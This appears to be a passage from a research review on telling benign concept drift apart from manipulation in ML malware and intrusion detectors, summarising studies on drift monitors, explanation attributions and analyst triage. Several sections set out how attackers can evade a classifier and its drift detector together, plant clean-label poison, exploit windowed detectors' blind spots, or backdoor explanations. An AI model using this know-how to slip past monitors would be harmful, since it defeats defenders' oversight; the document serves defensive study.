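E2D2 monitors an intrusion detector that has learned only benign traffic. The detector is an autoencoder, and its anomaly score for a flow is the error it makes in rebuilding that flow. In the default setup, a feature's attribution is the gradient of this score. E2D2 turns each feature's median attribution in a 500-flow window into a standardised shift:

z = (μₜ − μ₀) / max(m₀, 0.05)

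Here μₜ is the feature's median attribution in the current window, μ₀ is its median in the reference windows, and m₀ is its normal spread. The minimum of 0.05 keeps a feature that hardly ever varies from producing enormous shifts, and E2D2 also caps every shift at 10 in either direction. The average size of the five largest shifts is the drift intensity score, and E2D2 raises an alarm when it exceeds

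θ = median of the reference scores + 2 × their median absolute deviation

Suppose the five largest shifts in a window are 6, −3, 1, 0.6 and −0.4. The drift intensity is (6 + 3 + 1 + 0.6 + 0.4) / 5 = 2.2. If the reference scores have a median of 1.0 and a deviation of 0.3, the threshold is 1.6, so the window sets off an alarm.

The calculation drops the sign of each shift and the name of the feature that shifted. Another window with shifts of the same sizes in five other features would also score 2.2, whether a new router or an intruder caused them. Any evidence of the cause would have to be in the list of features that E2D2 attaches to the alarm.

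The threshold is also based on little data. E2D2 uses five reference windows, and neighbouring windows share half their flows, so the reference period covers only about 1,500 flows. This small sample probably accounts for some of the false alarms.

### Benign change gave the strongest signal

Nugraha and Bauschert built four scenarios from each of five public traffic datasets, with the change starting halfway through the stream. The table gives the averages for the default setup, with AUC calculated over windows instead of single samples.

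| Scenario | What changed | F1 | AUC | False alarms per 100 quiet windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden change in user behaviour | Five features of benign traffic shifted abruptly | 0.809 | 0.961 | 50.4 |
| New attack | Real attacks replaced 30% of the flows | 0.757 | 0.851 | 52.9 |
| Infrastructure upgrade | Five features of benign traffic gradually doubled | 0.739 | 0.909 | 51.6 |
| Attackers changing their behaviour | Random noise altered the attack flows, a fifth of the traffic | 0.678 | 0.773 | 23.6 |

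Measured by AUC, both benign changes were easier to detect than either hostile one. If a large shift were a sign of an attack, the hostile changes should have been easier to detect.

The comparison is uneven, though, because the random shift in user behaviour was three times as strong as the noise added to the attacks and affected every flow instead of one in five. A median barely moves when only a fifth of the window changes. The ranking therefore partly reflects how strongly the researchers altered the data in each scenario, and it doesn't establish that benign changes are larger in real networks. It does show that the score depends on the size and spread of a change, so an upgrade that affects nearly every flow could shift the score more than a careful intruder who affects only a few.

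False alarms make a large shift even weaker evidence of manipulation. Suppose 100 of 1,000 windows contain a real change and attackers caused half of those changes. At E2D2's average recall of 0.88, the changed windows would produce about 88 alarms. At the average rate of 44.6 false alarms per 100 unchanged windows, the other 900 would produce about 401. Only about 44 of the 489 alarms, or 9%, would involve an attacker.

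Nugraha and Bauschert then compared 48 versions of E2D2 and added a filter that raises an alarm only after three windows in a row exceed 1.25 times the threshold. The filter cut the best version's false alarms from 45.3 to 29.6 per 100 quiet windows and raised its F1 score from 0.802 to 0.848. They chose both the version and the filter based on results from the test streams, so those figures somewhat overstate its performance. A standard detector that monitors only the statistics of the traffic features, without using the model, still did better, with an F1 score of 0.868 and an AUC of 0.951, compared with E2D2's AUC of 0.857.

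Using the model's attributions therefore seems to have lost some information about whether anything had changed. Attributions could still be better than raw features at showing the cause, but nobody in this study tried to predict the cause from either. It is also discouraging that E2D2 performed worst when it monitored only the flows with high anomaly scores, where attacks should be concentrated. Nugraha and Bauschert suggest that drift changes which flows score high, so the group becomes unstable.

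### What the list of features adds

For each alarm, E2D2 lists the smallest set of features that accounts for at least 80% of the total shift, usually one or two features. Nugraha and Bauschert argue that this kind of information is essential for deciding whether a change is a benign update or a threat. They checked the lists against the features they had altered, but didn't ask anyone to make that decision.

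The listed features overlapped little with the ones the researchers altered. The number of features in both sets, divided by the number in either, was 0.24 for the infrastructure upgrade, 0.22 for the change in user behaviour and 0.12 for the change in attackers' behaviour. Much of this is because the lists were short. If a list averages 1.4 features and the researchers altered five, the overlap can't exceed about 0.28 even when every listed feature is right. The lists for the upgrade came close to that limit. For the attackers' change, the limit was about 0.32 but the overlap was only 0.12, so the lists were least accurate for the change an analyst would most need them to explain. Some of the mismatches may not be errors, because altering one feature can change the attributions of others.

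Explanation profiles can track changes in traffic well. *Online Framework for Intrusion Detection Systems with Explainable Concept Drift Detection* (Drago, Lorusso and colleagues, 2026) describes a second monitor, which compares the average importance of each feature in a batch of 1,000 connections with its importance in a reference batch. The researchers arranged a public dataset so that unfamiliar traffic arrived around batch 65 and the original traffic came back around batch 85. The importance profile changed sharply and then largely returned to its earlier form.

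A profile can help a team recognise conditions it has seen before. If last December's profile coincided with a known seasonal service, seeing that profile again this December is a useful clue. But the unfamiliar traffic in the experiment mixed new benign connections with new attacks, and the profile could not show which had changed it. The profile also depended on the model. For the same traffic, a random forest and a boosted-tree model produced different profiles and different drift scores over time.

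### Tracing a decline to two families

Chow and colleagues (2023) did identify causes, but doing so took considerable work. They used the five largest malware families in the 2014–2018 Android data that Barbero and colleagues had used to test Transcendent. They trained a linear classifier on the first six months and measured how its performance declined over the following months.

For each later month, they trained two more classifiers, adding malware and benign apps from half of that month's apps to one and only the malware from that half to the other. They then tested both, along with the original classifier, on the other half. Wherever the extra data improved the results, the original classifier had lacked information about that month's apps. Adding the benign apps made almost no difference, so new benign software explained little of the decline.

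Kamol and colleagues found that benign apps changed more than malware, but such changes can alter a detector's explanations without causing errors. Harmless changes could therefore trigger most of an explanation monitor's alarms, while the detector's errors had other causes.

The losses in this dataset came mainly from dnotua and Airpush. Dnotua was absent from the first six months, which makes it new-class drift. Chow and colleagues compared explanations of the dnotua samples that the original classifier missed. The original classifier gave the address of Google Tag Manager, a legitimate tracking tool, an average weight of 0.69, while the classifier trained on some of the month's apps gave it 41.65. The address appeared in 89% of dnotua samples but also in 39% of benign apps.

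Neither explanation would have led an analyst to the cause. The original classifier gave almost no weight to the feature that mattered because it had never learned to use it. After retraining, the top feature was a common tool that could equally suggest a popular new library or an attacker's trigger. Chow and colleagues identified the new family because they had family labels for every sample and could retrain the classifier month by month, but a team facing a new alarm has no such labels and can't retrain this way.

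Explanations were more informative once the family was known. The two most important features for a family called Revmob stayed the same over time, and a classifier trained on its early samples caught every later one. Airpush's top features changed, and a classifier trained on its early samples caught only 51% of the later ones. The attributions were thus consistent with Revmob being stable and Airpush undergoing in-class evolution. They didn't show whether Airpush's developers had changed it to evade detection. Chow and colleagues also warn that biased data collection, which has nothing to do with the software itself, can look like drift.

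### Drift alarms and poisoned samples

The timing of an alarm might reveal the cause of a change, even if explanations rarely do. In their study of internet-connected devices, Nwokoye and colleagues checked whether drift alarms coincided with samples they had poisoned. The alarms came from each classifier's predictions, so the study provides indirect evidence about explanations.

When Nwokoye and colleagues flipped labels, no drift alarm coincided with a poisoned sample in any test. When they added noise to the features instead, six setups had one match each. In one of those setups, only one of the detector's 24 alarms fell on a poisoned sample. They conclude that a team shouldn't treat observed drift as conclusive proof of poisoning.

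The conclusion is sensible, but the count of matches is weaker evidence than it seems. In some tests, every training sample was poisoned, so any alarm on the training data would have to coincide with a poisoned sample. The study reports no matches in those tests either, so the alarms were probably raised on separate test data, where an exact match with a training sample means little. Poisoning can also cause damage long after the poisoned sample arrives, so a useful alarm might come much later than the sample.

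The variation between classifiers is better evidence. For one of them, adding noise to 40% of the training samples cut the alarms from 13 to none. A team that treated alarms as signs of an attack would have suspected one in the clean data and missed the one in the poisoned data. The study used one dataset and didn't repeat its runs, so the exact counts could change.

### When the drift is itself an attack

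Some of the evidence that explanations can track drift has a more basic flaw, because the drift being tracked is manipulation. *Detecting and Explaining Malware Family Evolution Using Rule-Based Drift Analysis*, published in February 2026, reports 92.08% accuracy in detecting drift in six families of Windows malware. The method learns readable rules that describe a family, such as a particular value in a file's header combined with a range for another feature. It then learns rules from a newer version of the family and measures how often the two sets disagree about the same samples. An analyst can see from the rules which conditions have changed.

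To set a baseline, the researchers split each original family in half and measured the distance between the rules from the two halves. They set the threshold midway between the average of these distances and the average distance to the evolved samples. The method made 38 errors in 480 trials. The researchers seem to have set the threshold using the same experiments that measured the errors, which would make the method look more accurate than it would be on new data.

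The evolved samples are the larger problem. The researchers produced them with a tool that alters malware to get past a classifier, and kept only the samples that succeeded. These alterations affect only malware, depend on a particular model and are meant to defeat it, so they have all three of Sethi and Kantardzic's marks of adversarial drift. The 92.08% is therefore a result about evasive malware, and can't show that the rules would detect a family whose developers had added a feature or switched compilers. Because one tool produced all the evolved samples, the rules may also reflect traces the tool left.

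A test trained on such data to separate drift from manipulation would learn to treat the two as the same. E2D2's experiments have the opposite problem, since they use random, untargeted noise to represent attackers changing their behaviour.

*Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, a related study from April 2026 with one researcher in common, used samples in the order they appeared. It covers the six largest malware families among the Windows programs in the EMBER2024 dataset. The researchers trained small decision trees on successive two-month windows, extracted the trees' rules and tested whether changes in the rules went along with changes in accuracy in the next window. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two quantities always rise together, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one always falls as the other rises.

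The best average correlation was 0.419, for trees that told one malware family from another, with individual results from 0.09 to 0.81. For trees that separated a family from benign files, which is closer to what a detector does, the correlation could be positive for one family and negative for another. One measure of rule change had a correlation of 0.8 for the family wacatac and −0.85 for cosmu. Each figure comes from only a few windows, so some of this spread is probably due to chance.

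Results were more uneven across families when the drift was real. On generated samples, the February method made no errors for two of the six families and was wrong in fewer than a quarter of trials for the worst. On samples in their natural order, no single measure worked consistently for every family. The 92.08% accuracy and the 0.419 correlation are different measures, so they can't be compared directly.

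The EMBER2024 families are real data, and nobody knew when drift had begun in them, so the researchers used changes in accuracy and in the data as substitutes for a known start date. For future work, they suggest a simulated adversarial dataset in which they control when drift starts. That dataset would have known start dates, but it would again use manipulation to represent drift.

### Explanations that move while the verdict stays

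An explanation can also change when neither drift nor an attacker has done anything important. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* measures how attributions respond to small input changes, with an index defined as

ESI = 1 − average of D(ε) / D(ε_max)

D(ε) is how far the attributions move on average when the input changes by up to ε, and ε_max is the largest change tested, 0.3 standard deviations per feature. The index is 0.5 if the attributions move steadily as the input change grows, and close to 0 if almost all of the movement happens at the smallest change.

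One attack was so ineffective against a boosted-tree model that its changes were close to random. On phishing addresses, the model's average accuracy was 0.980 under this attack and 0.981 on unaltered data, but the attributions still moved. The index for boosted trees was between 0.06 and 0.16, so most of the movement came with the smallest changes. Random forests were a little steadier, at 0.14 to 0.29.

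The index describes the shape of the movement but not its size, so a low value doesn't prove that an analyst would notice a difference. The figures also come from single runs. Still, the software computed exact SHAP values for these tree models, so approximation error can't explain the movement. The model spreads its score differently over the features when the input shifts slightly, even if the verdict stays the same. Ordinary measurement variation could cause this as easily as a failed attack could.

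Retraining can also change a model's explanations. In *From Hardening to Understanding*, Al-Essa, Qatawneh and colleagues (2026) trained three intrusion detectors with the same network design. One learned from the ordinary training data, one also learned from adversarial samples, and one also learned from realistic examples close to the boundary between classes. They compared which features each detector relied on overall, and report that the boundary examples made the detector rely more on features with a clear security meaning, especially for rare attacks.

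All three had the same network traffic to classify. A team that retrains its detector to resist attacks may therefore see its explanations change even if nothing on the network has. Before looking for an attacker, the team should run the old and new models on the same stored samples. If the explanations still differ, the new model accounts for at least part of the change.

### The dataset that would settle it

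To test whether an attribution shows why it changed, researchers need data in which they know the cause of every change. Existing datasets supply only part of this. Those ordered by time record when a sample appeared and whether antivirus engines consider it malicious, but not why it changed. Attack experiments record the cause but usually use a fixed dataset with no natural drift. According to *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026), a study of Android malware, earlier work on drift over time has mostly measured performance on clean data.

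A suitable dataset would start with several years of real software in chronological order. For benign changes, it could use successive releases from known developers, whose release notes document what they changed. For malware, it would need analysts' records of when each family appeared and how it evolved. A test team would then attack the same detector at recorded dates, using both evasion and clean-label poisoning. Some team members should know about the explanation monitor and try to avoid triggering it. The dataset would also need to record every parsing failure and retraining, since either can change an explanation. Some attacks by outsiders would remain hidden in the real samples, so the documented releases would have to be the main examples of benign change.

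The size of the changes matters as much as their labels. For each attack, the dataset should contain a benign change that moves the attributions about as far and affects about as many samples. Otherwise, a test that appears to detect attacks could be detecting only a difference in size between the attacks and the benign changes in that dataset.

Researchers could then train one model to predict the cause from attributions and another to predict it from raw features, and test both models on software and attack methods that neither had seen. If attributions did better, they would be worth monitoring as evidence of cause. If raw features did as well, explanations would be convenient for the analyst but would not improve the diagnosis. If neither model did better than guessing, a team would have to look for the cause outside the sample, in records of who uploaded it and what else they had sent.

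## Can manipulation pass as ordinary drift?

An analyst can look for the cause of a change only after noticing it. Retraining on drift, rejecting samples and quarantining them all begin with a sample that looks unusual, so a manipulated sample that looks ordinary gets past all three. Sethi and Kantardzic warned of this in 2018, noting that most drift detectors assume drift is independent of the deployed classifier, an assumption that fails for adversarial drift.

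Manipulation has to change something, and a large change may be easy to notice. In August 2026, Yang, Lie and Papernot tested whether an attacker can fool a malware classifier without alerting the drift detector running beside it.

### Fooling two models at once

The researchers paired a neural-network classifier with either CADE or Transcendent. An altered malware sample succeeded only if the classifier labelled it benign and its drift score kept it out of the 500 files that analysts examined. The attacker knew a tenth of the training data and had no access to either model. On Bodmas, the Windows dataset, the attacker could change only 17 of the 2,381 features, because other changes might break the program.

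Larger changes worked better against the classifier alone. Success rose from about 78% with the smallest changes to between 96% and 100% with the largest on the Windows data, and from about 72% to between 95% and 99% on Android apps. But with CADE added, the joint success rate could fall as the changes grew. The paper shows the joint rates only in charts, so the size of the fall is less clear than its direction.

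A classifier's verdict depends on which side of a decision boundary a sample falls, while CADE's score depends on the sample's distance from the centre of the nearest class. Suppose benign files cluster around 0 on a line, mostly within 1 of that centre, malware clusters around 10, and the boundary is at 5. If an attacker's changes move a malicious file to −6, it is 11 from the boundary on the benign side, so the classifier gives it a very low malware score. But CADE flags the file because it is 6 from the benign centre, in a region where no ordinary software lies.

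Transcendent would probably accept the same file, because in the main test by Barbero and colleagues it calculated p-values from a file's distance to the decision boundary. For this reason, large changes designed to fool the classifier worked better against Transcendent than against CADE. A file at 4 would be harder for the attacker to get accepted, because it lies just past the boundary, where Transcendent treats files as doubtful.

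Transcendent's robustness also depended on its underlying model. On the Windows data, attackers defeated it much more often when it used the plain classifier's internal representation than when it used a contrastive autoencoder like CADE's. Contrastive training pushes benign files and malware far apart in the representation, so an attacker has to change a malicious file's position more to make it look benign. An ordinary classifier only has to put the two classes on opposite sides of a boundary and can leave them close together.

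CADE and Transcendent therefore tend to miss different files, so a team that ran both might catch more than with either alone. The study didn't test that combination, or an attacker who designed changes against both kinds of model at once. Such an attacker might do better than these results suggest.

A manipulated file could also pass this test without looking normal. The Windows month contained 6,212 files, so the analysts' labelling budget covered only the oddest 8%. A file could be odder than nine-tenths of the month's files and still pass. With a larger budget, an analyst might have examined it.

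Other studies also found that attackers face a trade-off. *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection* (Acharya and Zhang, 2026) found that manipulated samples can stay statistically close to ordinary malware, but that very few of these samples evaded the classifier. *When Adversarial Perturbations meet Concept Drift* (Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi, 2024) studied intrusion detectors and found that some alterations backfired on the attacker when the data had drifted. It called the subject an open problem.

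### When more poison works less well

Yang, Lie and Papernot found a similar effect with clean-label poisoning. Planting more files helped the attacker a little against the classifier alone. In one Windows test, success rose from 87% with 100 planted files to 91% with 1,000. But malware carrying the trigger also moved further from the benign centre in CADE's compressed space, from an average distance of 1.15 to 2.33. This made the malware more likely to reach an analyst, so the joint success rate against the classifier and CADE could fall.

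This is a side effect of training CADE's autoencoder to rebuild every sample from a few numbers, which means it has to keep similar samples slightly apart. Room near the benign centre is limited, so as planted files fill it, the network starts placing samples with the trigger further out.

A team can't rely on this protection. When the autoencoder compressed each Windows file to 128 numbers instead of 8, it had more room, and the distance hardly changed as the number of planted files rose from 100 (0.63) to 1,000 (0.59). On Android apps, which have many more features, the distance could grow even in the larger network. Every file added during retraining in the experiment was also planted. In practice, genuine new software would take up some of the same space, and nobody knows whether that would strengthen the effect or hide it.

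### Changes that some monitors cannot detect

CADE and Transcendent score one sample at a time, but many other drift detectors compare two windows of data. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2025) proves which changes these window-based detectors must miss, even with unlimited data and a better statistical test.

Let f(t) be the share of traffic at time t that comes from some new source. The detector compares pairs of windows, W₁ and W₂. It misses the change whenever the average share is the same in both windows of every pair:

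(1/|W₁|) ∫ f(t) dt over W₁ = (1/|W₂|) ∫ f(t) dt over W₂

Suppose a company runs its backups only at weekends, and its monitor compares each week with the week before. Each week contains one weekend, so the weekly averages always match, even though the traffic changes completely every Saturday. A monitor that compares each day with the day before would raise an alarm.

The researchers confirmed this on artificial data. A detector with two sliding windows found nothing when the stream repeated with a period equal to the window length. Its smallest p-value was above 0.27 in about nine runs out of ten, where a value near zero would have signalled drift. A detector that compared each window with all the earlier data found the change every time or nearly every time. Combining detectors with different windows therefore leaves fewer changes undetected, and detectors that look for changes inside a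 single window avoid the problem altogether. The hidden changes may also be fragile, because the averages have to match closely.

A team can use the same limit to its advantage. Hinder and colleagues monitored the pressure in a water network, where demand follows daily and weekly cycles. Their detector flagged weekends when it used one-day windows, but mainly flagged a leak when it used one-week windows. The choice of window determined which changes counted as drift, which is why *The Window Dilemma* (2026) argues that drift detection has no single right answer.

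### Adapting to drift does not stop manipulation

Drift might give an attacker less cover if a team's model keeps up with it. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) tested this in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, using AdvDA, the training method from *Revisiting Concept Drift in Windows Malware Detection*. They updated the detector each month with 500 labelled samples and tested it on the next month's malware, from August to December 2024. In each test month, 35% to 50% of the malware families had been absent the month before.

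They considered two attackers. One had full access to the model and could alter its input directly. The other could only see the detector's scores and had to keep the malware working. The table shows how often each attack helped previously detected malware evade each of five versions of the detector, and the share of unaltered malware each version caught.

| Version of the detector | Full access, larger changes | Scores only | Unaltered malware caught |
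|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| Trained against small full-access changes | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| Trained against larger full-access changes | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
| Trained against the scores-only attack, new data only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| Trained against the scores-only attack, old and new data | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

Training against one attack gave little or no protection from the other. Even within one kind of attack, larger changes still succeeded three times in four against the version trained on small changes, which cut the success rate of small changes to 3.2%.

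The undefended detector's resistance to the second attacker is the most encouraging result, though it may have little to do with adapting to drift. AdvDA turned each program into an image in this experiment, and Li and colleagues think its image-recognition network smoothed out the small, local changes the attacker made. They also attacked only malware that every version had detected, which leaves out borderline cases. Because the benign files had no dates, only the malware could drift.

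*REPLICANT* (2026) similarly found, over three years of data, that retraining for drift does not protect a model from manipulation. Regular retraining on newly labelled samples gave the best performance on unaltered software, but attackers with full access to the model still succeeded 98.2% of the time, and those without it 88.5%. Training on manipulated samples stopped nearly all the attacks but did little about drift. Only retraining on both kinds of sample dealt with both problems. It cut the success rate of full-access attacks to 0.6% with almost no loss of performance on unaltered software.

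An adaptive model can also prevent a monitor that relies on rising errors from raising an alarm. In *The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026), a classifier's small continuous updates absorbed 98.6% of the temporary rise in errors after a change, leaving the outside monitor little to detect. The lack of an alarm showed only that the model had adjusted to a real change. The monitor could also have failed to raise an alarm if the model had adjusted to planted data.

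### Older models are easier to fool

Models that don't adapt have a different problem, which *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* studied in Android detectors using apps from 2008 to 2020. The researchers trained seven kinds of classifier on each year's apps, tested them on apps from later years, and measured how much their accuracy under attack fell compared with a test on apps from the training year.

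The loss grew with the gap, with a rank correlation of 0.56 to 0.76 depending on the features and on whether the apps ran on real phones or emulators. Some of the loss is ordinary ageing, because accuracy on unaltered apps also fell. In several tests, however, accuracy under attack fell faster. This may be because drift moves apps closer to the decision boundary, where a smaller change is enough to flip the verdict.

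Retraining on all the data collected so far had mixed results. For declared features such as permissions, it cut the average loss from 0.105 to 0.036 on emulators and from 0.096 to 0.014 on real phones. For counts of system calls, the loss rose from 0.180 to 0.227 on emulators and from 0.169 to 0.187 on real phones. The attacks changed feature values without building working apps, and the study shows only an association between drift and the weakness. If the pattern holds, a detector may be easiest to fool when it is most out of date. At that point it also flags a lot of genuine new software, so a manipulated sample may not stand out.

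### What a flag and a missing flag are worth

Suppose 20 of the 6,212 files in the Windows month were manipulated and half of them reached the analysts' list of 500. Only 10 of the 500 flagged files, or 2%, would then be manipulated. That is about six times the rate among all the files, so a flag is some evidence of manipulation, but an analyst who assumed an attack each time would be wrong 49 times out of 50.

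The other 10 manipulated files would be among the 5,712 that nobody examined. The chance that an unflagged file is manipulated would fall only from 0.32% to 0.18%. If the attacker reduced the share of manipulated files that were flagged to 8%, the same as for files in general, flagged and unflagged files would be equally likely to be manipulated.

### An attacker who also targets the explanation

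In the experiments by Yang, Lie and Papernot, the analysts received a ranked list of files without explanations, and any malware among the 500 counted as caught. Real analysts work quickly and may rely on the explanation to decide whether a flagged file deserves a closer look. An attacker therefore might not need to keep a file off the list if its explanation looks harmless.

Earlier research suggests this is a realistic concern. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that a manipulated Android malware model can highlight benign features as its explanation, whatever malicious signs an app contains. The attacker in that study could modify the model itself, which is more access than Yang, Lie and Papernot gave theirs. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) also lists manipulation of SHAP's output among the reasons not to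 rely on SHAP alone.

The missing experiment would combine these threats by requiring an attacker to get malware past the classifier and then past either the drift detector or an analyst reading the explanation. The analysts would work through a realistic queue of new legitimate software, new malware families and manipulated files, without knowing how many of each it contained. Some would see explanations from the classifier, some would see explanations from a separate model such as CADE's, and some would see none. If the analysts with explanations caught fewer manipulated files than those without, the explanations would be helping the attacker. Comparing the two kinds of explanation would also show whether explanations are safer when they come from a model the attacker has not targeted.

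## How analysts decide what a flag means

If a model's explanations don't show why they changed, analysts may still be able to find out from evidence that no detector receives, such as a publisher's release notes or the record of who uploaded a file. But each piece of that evidence fits more than one cause, and researchers have barely measured how well analysts combine them.

### One flagged file

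Suppose a security company's detector gives a label-printing program a score of 0.10, where anything above 0.50 counts as malware. The average score is 0.40, so the attributions total −0.30. A block of data stored in the file contributes −0.18, a value that the compiler wrote into the file's header contributes −0.07, and a call to a compression library contributes −0.05. None of these features mattered on the reference data, so a monitor flags the file. The file came from a public feed and will enter the training data next month unless an analyst objects. The analyst has to decide whether the program is harmful and, separately, whether the company should train on it.

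The easiest check is whether a known software release explains the features. The compiler's developer published a new version three weeks ago, and a test program built with it has the same header value. That supports drift, but only for one feature, and malware authors use new compilers too. Finding no matching release would be weak evidence of an attack, because organisations often fail to record their own changes. An analyst interviewed for *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) described a surge of unusual network traffic that puzzled even the networking team. It came from a new security tool that nobody had told the analysts about.

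Next, the analyst looks for similar files. If earlier versions from the same publisher contained the same block, the cause would probably be an ordinary update; if the closest matches belonged to a known malware family, it would probably be in-class evolution. In this case, the analyst finds 60 small, harmless programs that share the block but come from unrelated publishers. Someone may have planted them, but a packaging tool that adds the block to every program would produce the same cluster. Digital signatures, which identify a file's publisher, can help sort the group, although attackers sometimes sign files with stolen credentials.

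The choice of comparison files also matters. A manager interviewed for *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have* (Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2023) wanted to limit similar examples to the past 90 to 120 days because attack campaigns change quickly. This limit would help an analyst spot a recent campaign, but it could hide an older, legitimate version of the same product.

### Running the file and changing it

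The analyst then runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated computer that records what software does. The program compresses each print job, which explains the call to the compression library, but it never reads the block. Behaviour that matches a feature suggests that the feature is a real part of the program. A mismatch is a reason to look further, although it can have innocent causes. In *Trident*, the malware that the behaviour rules missed nearly always had a sparse sandbox report, sometimes because the program had crashed. Malware may also detect the sandbox and hide what it does.

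The explanation can also cause a mismatch. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* points out that SHAP values describe how a model's output depends on chosen combinations of features, which need not correspond to the malware's behaviour. The value of −0.18 could therefore describe the model correctly even though the program never uses the block.

The analyst removes the block from a copy of the program to find out whether it serves the program or only affects the detector. The copy still prints labels, but its score rises from 0.10 to 0.27. This resembles the perturbation test by Yudin and colleagues, except that the analyst can also see whether the program still works. If a feature changes the score a lot but does nothing for the program, that is evidence of manipulation. But legitimate programs often contain leftovers such as old icons and debugging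 data, and the block may have a use that the test didn't trigger, perhaps when a licence expires. Even if the program needs a feature, someone could still have chosen it to mislead the detector.

### Where it came from, and what an older model makes of it

Upload records show that one account submitted 48 of the 60 programs over four days. A burst of harmless files with the same odd feature supports poisoning, while a series of slightly different versions of one malicious program would point to evasion. *Trident* cites research that found malware developers uploading early versions to public scanning services and revising them until no product detected them. Even that pattern wouldn't show that the developer was targeting this detector. The uploader also may not have written the files, since researchers and companies submit other people's files in bulk.

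Finally, the analyst runs the file through a version of the detector from before the latest retraining. The file scores 0.33, and the block has no effect on the score. Both versions classify the program as benign, but only the newer one has learned to treat the block as a sign of harmless software. The company should look at the files added to the training data between the two versions. The comparison doesn't show whether those files were planted, because the model could have learned the same association from harmless programs made with a popular packaging tool. Some disagreement between versions is also normal under drift, since older models were trained on less of the new software. A separately trained model is a better check if its data came from elsewhere, but two models trained on the same planted files may share a backdoor.

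The analyst lets customers run the program but keeps all 60 files out of the training data for now, because the unused block and the single account make poisoning plausible enough to wait. The account and the cluster aren't independent evidence, though, because someone collecting programs made with one packaging tool would produce both. The analyst asks several publishers how they built their programs. If they name the same tool, and a test program built with it contains the same block, the analyst can release the files for training.

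### A framework that gathers the evidence

Software could collect some of this evidence before an analyst opens the file. In *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (November 2026), Alharbi and Syed propose a framework that produces one record for each Windows program without running it.

Each record's priority is the detector's score, calibrated so that about 80% of files with a priority of 0.8 should be malicious. The framework ranks each week's files by priority and lists the features with the largest attributions.

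It then translates those features, where possible, into entries from two public catalogues. One is ATT&CK, which describes techniques that real attackers have used, and the other describes malware behaviours. The dataset already lists reference techniques for many files, so the framework can measure how well the two sets agree:

C = 2|T_map ∩ T_ref| / (|T_map| + |T_ref|)

T_map is the set of techniques translated from the attributions, and T_ref is the reference set. C is their Dice coefficient, which is 1 when the sets are identical and 0 when they share no techniques. If T_map has three techniques, T_ref has five, and two appear in both, then C = (2 × 2) / (3 + 5) = 0.5.

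A high value of C makes an explanation plausible, but Alharbi and Syed acknowledge that it doesn't make the verdict correct, because the reference techniques come from analysis tools and antivirus labels rather than from watching the program run. The translation also leaves out features with no behavioural meaning, which is a serious gap when an explanation looks strange. In the label-printing program, only the compression library has a behavioural meaning. If the reference set lists only compression, C is a perfect 1, even though the calculation ignores the block that changed the score most.

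The framework also raises two kinds of drift flag. The first uses conformal evaluation, as Transcendent does, to mark files on which the detector's verdict may be unreliable. The second marks weeks when the features or scores, and optionally the attributions, differ from those of a reference period. Neither flag changes a file's priority.

Judging how strange a file is separately from how dangerous it is makes sense for an investigator looking for malware, because a strange file can be harmless. It is less useful for protecting training data. A planted harmless program would have a low priority, so its drift flag could fall near the bottom of a weekly list of 45,000 files. A company that retrains on new files would need a second queue for flagged files that are about to enter the training data.

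This protocol has no results yet. Alharbi and Syed plan to train on 52 weeks of data and test on the next 12. They also plan to examine whether the consistency score can separate correct from incorrect verdicts among the highest-priority files. They list manipulation as a limitation and don't plan to test it. Experts will review the output only if the project receives ethics approval, so the evaluation may not show whether the record helps anyone reach a decision.

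### The causes that analysts already look for

Analysts already distinguish between some causes of an alarm. Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 people who worked in security operations centres, which monitor an organisation's systems for attacks, and interviewed 21 people from seven such centres. One interviewee said that 99% of alarms were false positives, but further questioning showed that most of these were what another interviewee called "benign triggers", alarms that worked as designed but were set off by legitimate activity. For example, one customer set off an alarm for database attacks whenever it sold a drop table, because "drop table" is also a database command.

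To recognise a benign trigger, an analyst needs local knowledge, such as a customer's working hours or a recent company takeover. In the survey, 15 of the 20 participants agreed that keeping up with changes to the network was difficult but necessary for diagnosing an alert. Much the same knowledge would help an analyst recognise benign drift.

Manipulation of the model gets much less attention. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, analysed 115 million alerts logged by one centre over four years. A harmless file planted in training data fits none of the categories in their title well. Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 people, only two of whom used tools based on machine learning, so most had little reason to consider attacks on a model.

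Mink and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners about machine-learning security tools between November 2021 and September 2022. Only four named resistance to attack as an important factor in choosing a tool. Attitudes may have changed since then as machine learning has spread.

Of the 18 participants, 15 thought explanations that highlight features would help, and 16 thought similar examples would. One researcher wanted to know what had changed in an attack campaign, and why, instead of just retraining on the latest data. Others feared that a wrong explanation could lead an analyst to dismiss a real attack. A system such as DREAM, described by He and colleagues, lets analysts correct the behaviours in an explanation, but they first have to notice that something is wrong.

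Experience may not help an analyst judge an unfamiliar explanation. In *SoK* (2022), a security expert with more than ten years' experience compared explanations of a detector for malicious PDF files. The explanation methods ranked the features very differently, and the expert would trust only those that put the average position of images first. SHAP highlighted a feature that the expert had never considered a sign of malware, and the expert wanted to see real examples before relying on it. That caution is sensible, but an analyst who prefers explanations that match past experience may reject a correct account of something new. The case involves only one expert, so it doesn't show how common this problem is.

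### Right verdicts with the wrong reasons

Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) provide the closest measurement of human diagnosis in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* They gave 12 full-time analysts at a European security operations centre six real cases from that centre. The analysts had half an hour to decide whether each alarm was true or false and write down why. They could use their normal tools but not AI. The table shows how many of the 12 got each part right.

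| What caused the alarm | Correct verdict | Correct explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled security scan | 12 | 8 |
| Permitted traffic from developers | 11 | 1 |
| Infected machine contacting its controller | 9 | 5 |
| Routine Windows connection check | 9 | 2 |
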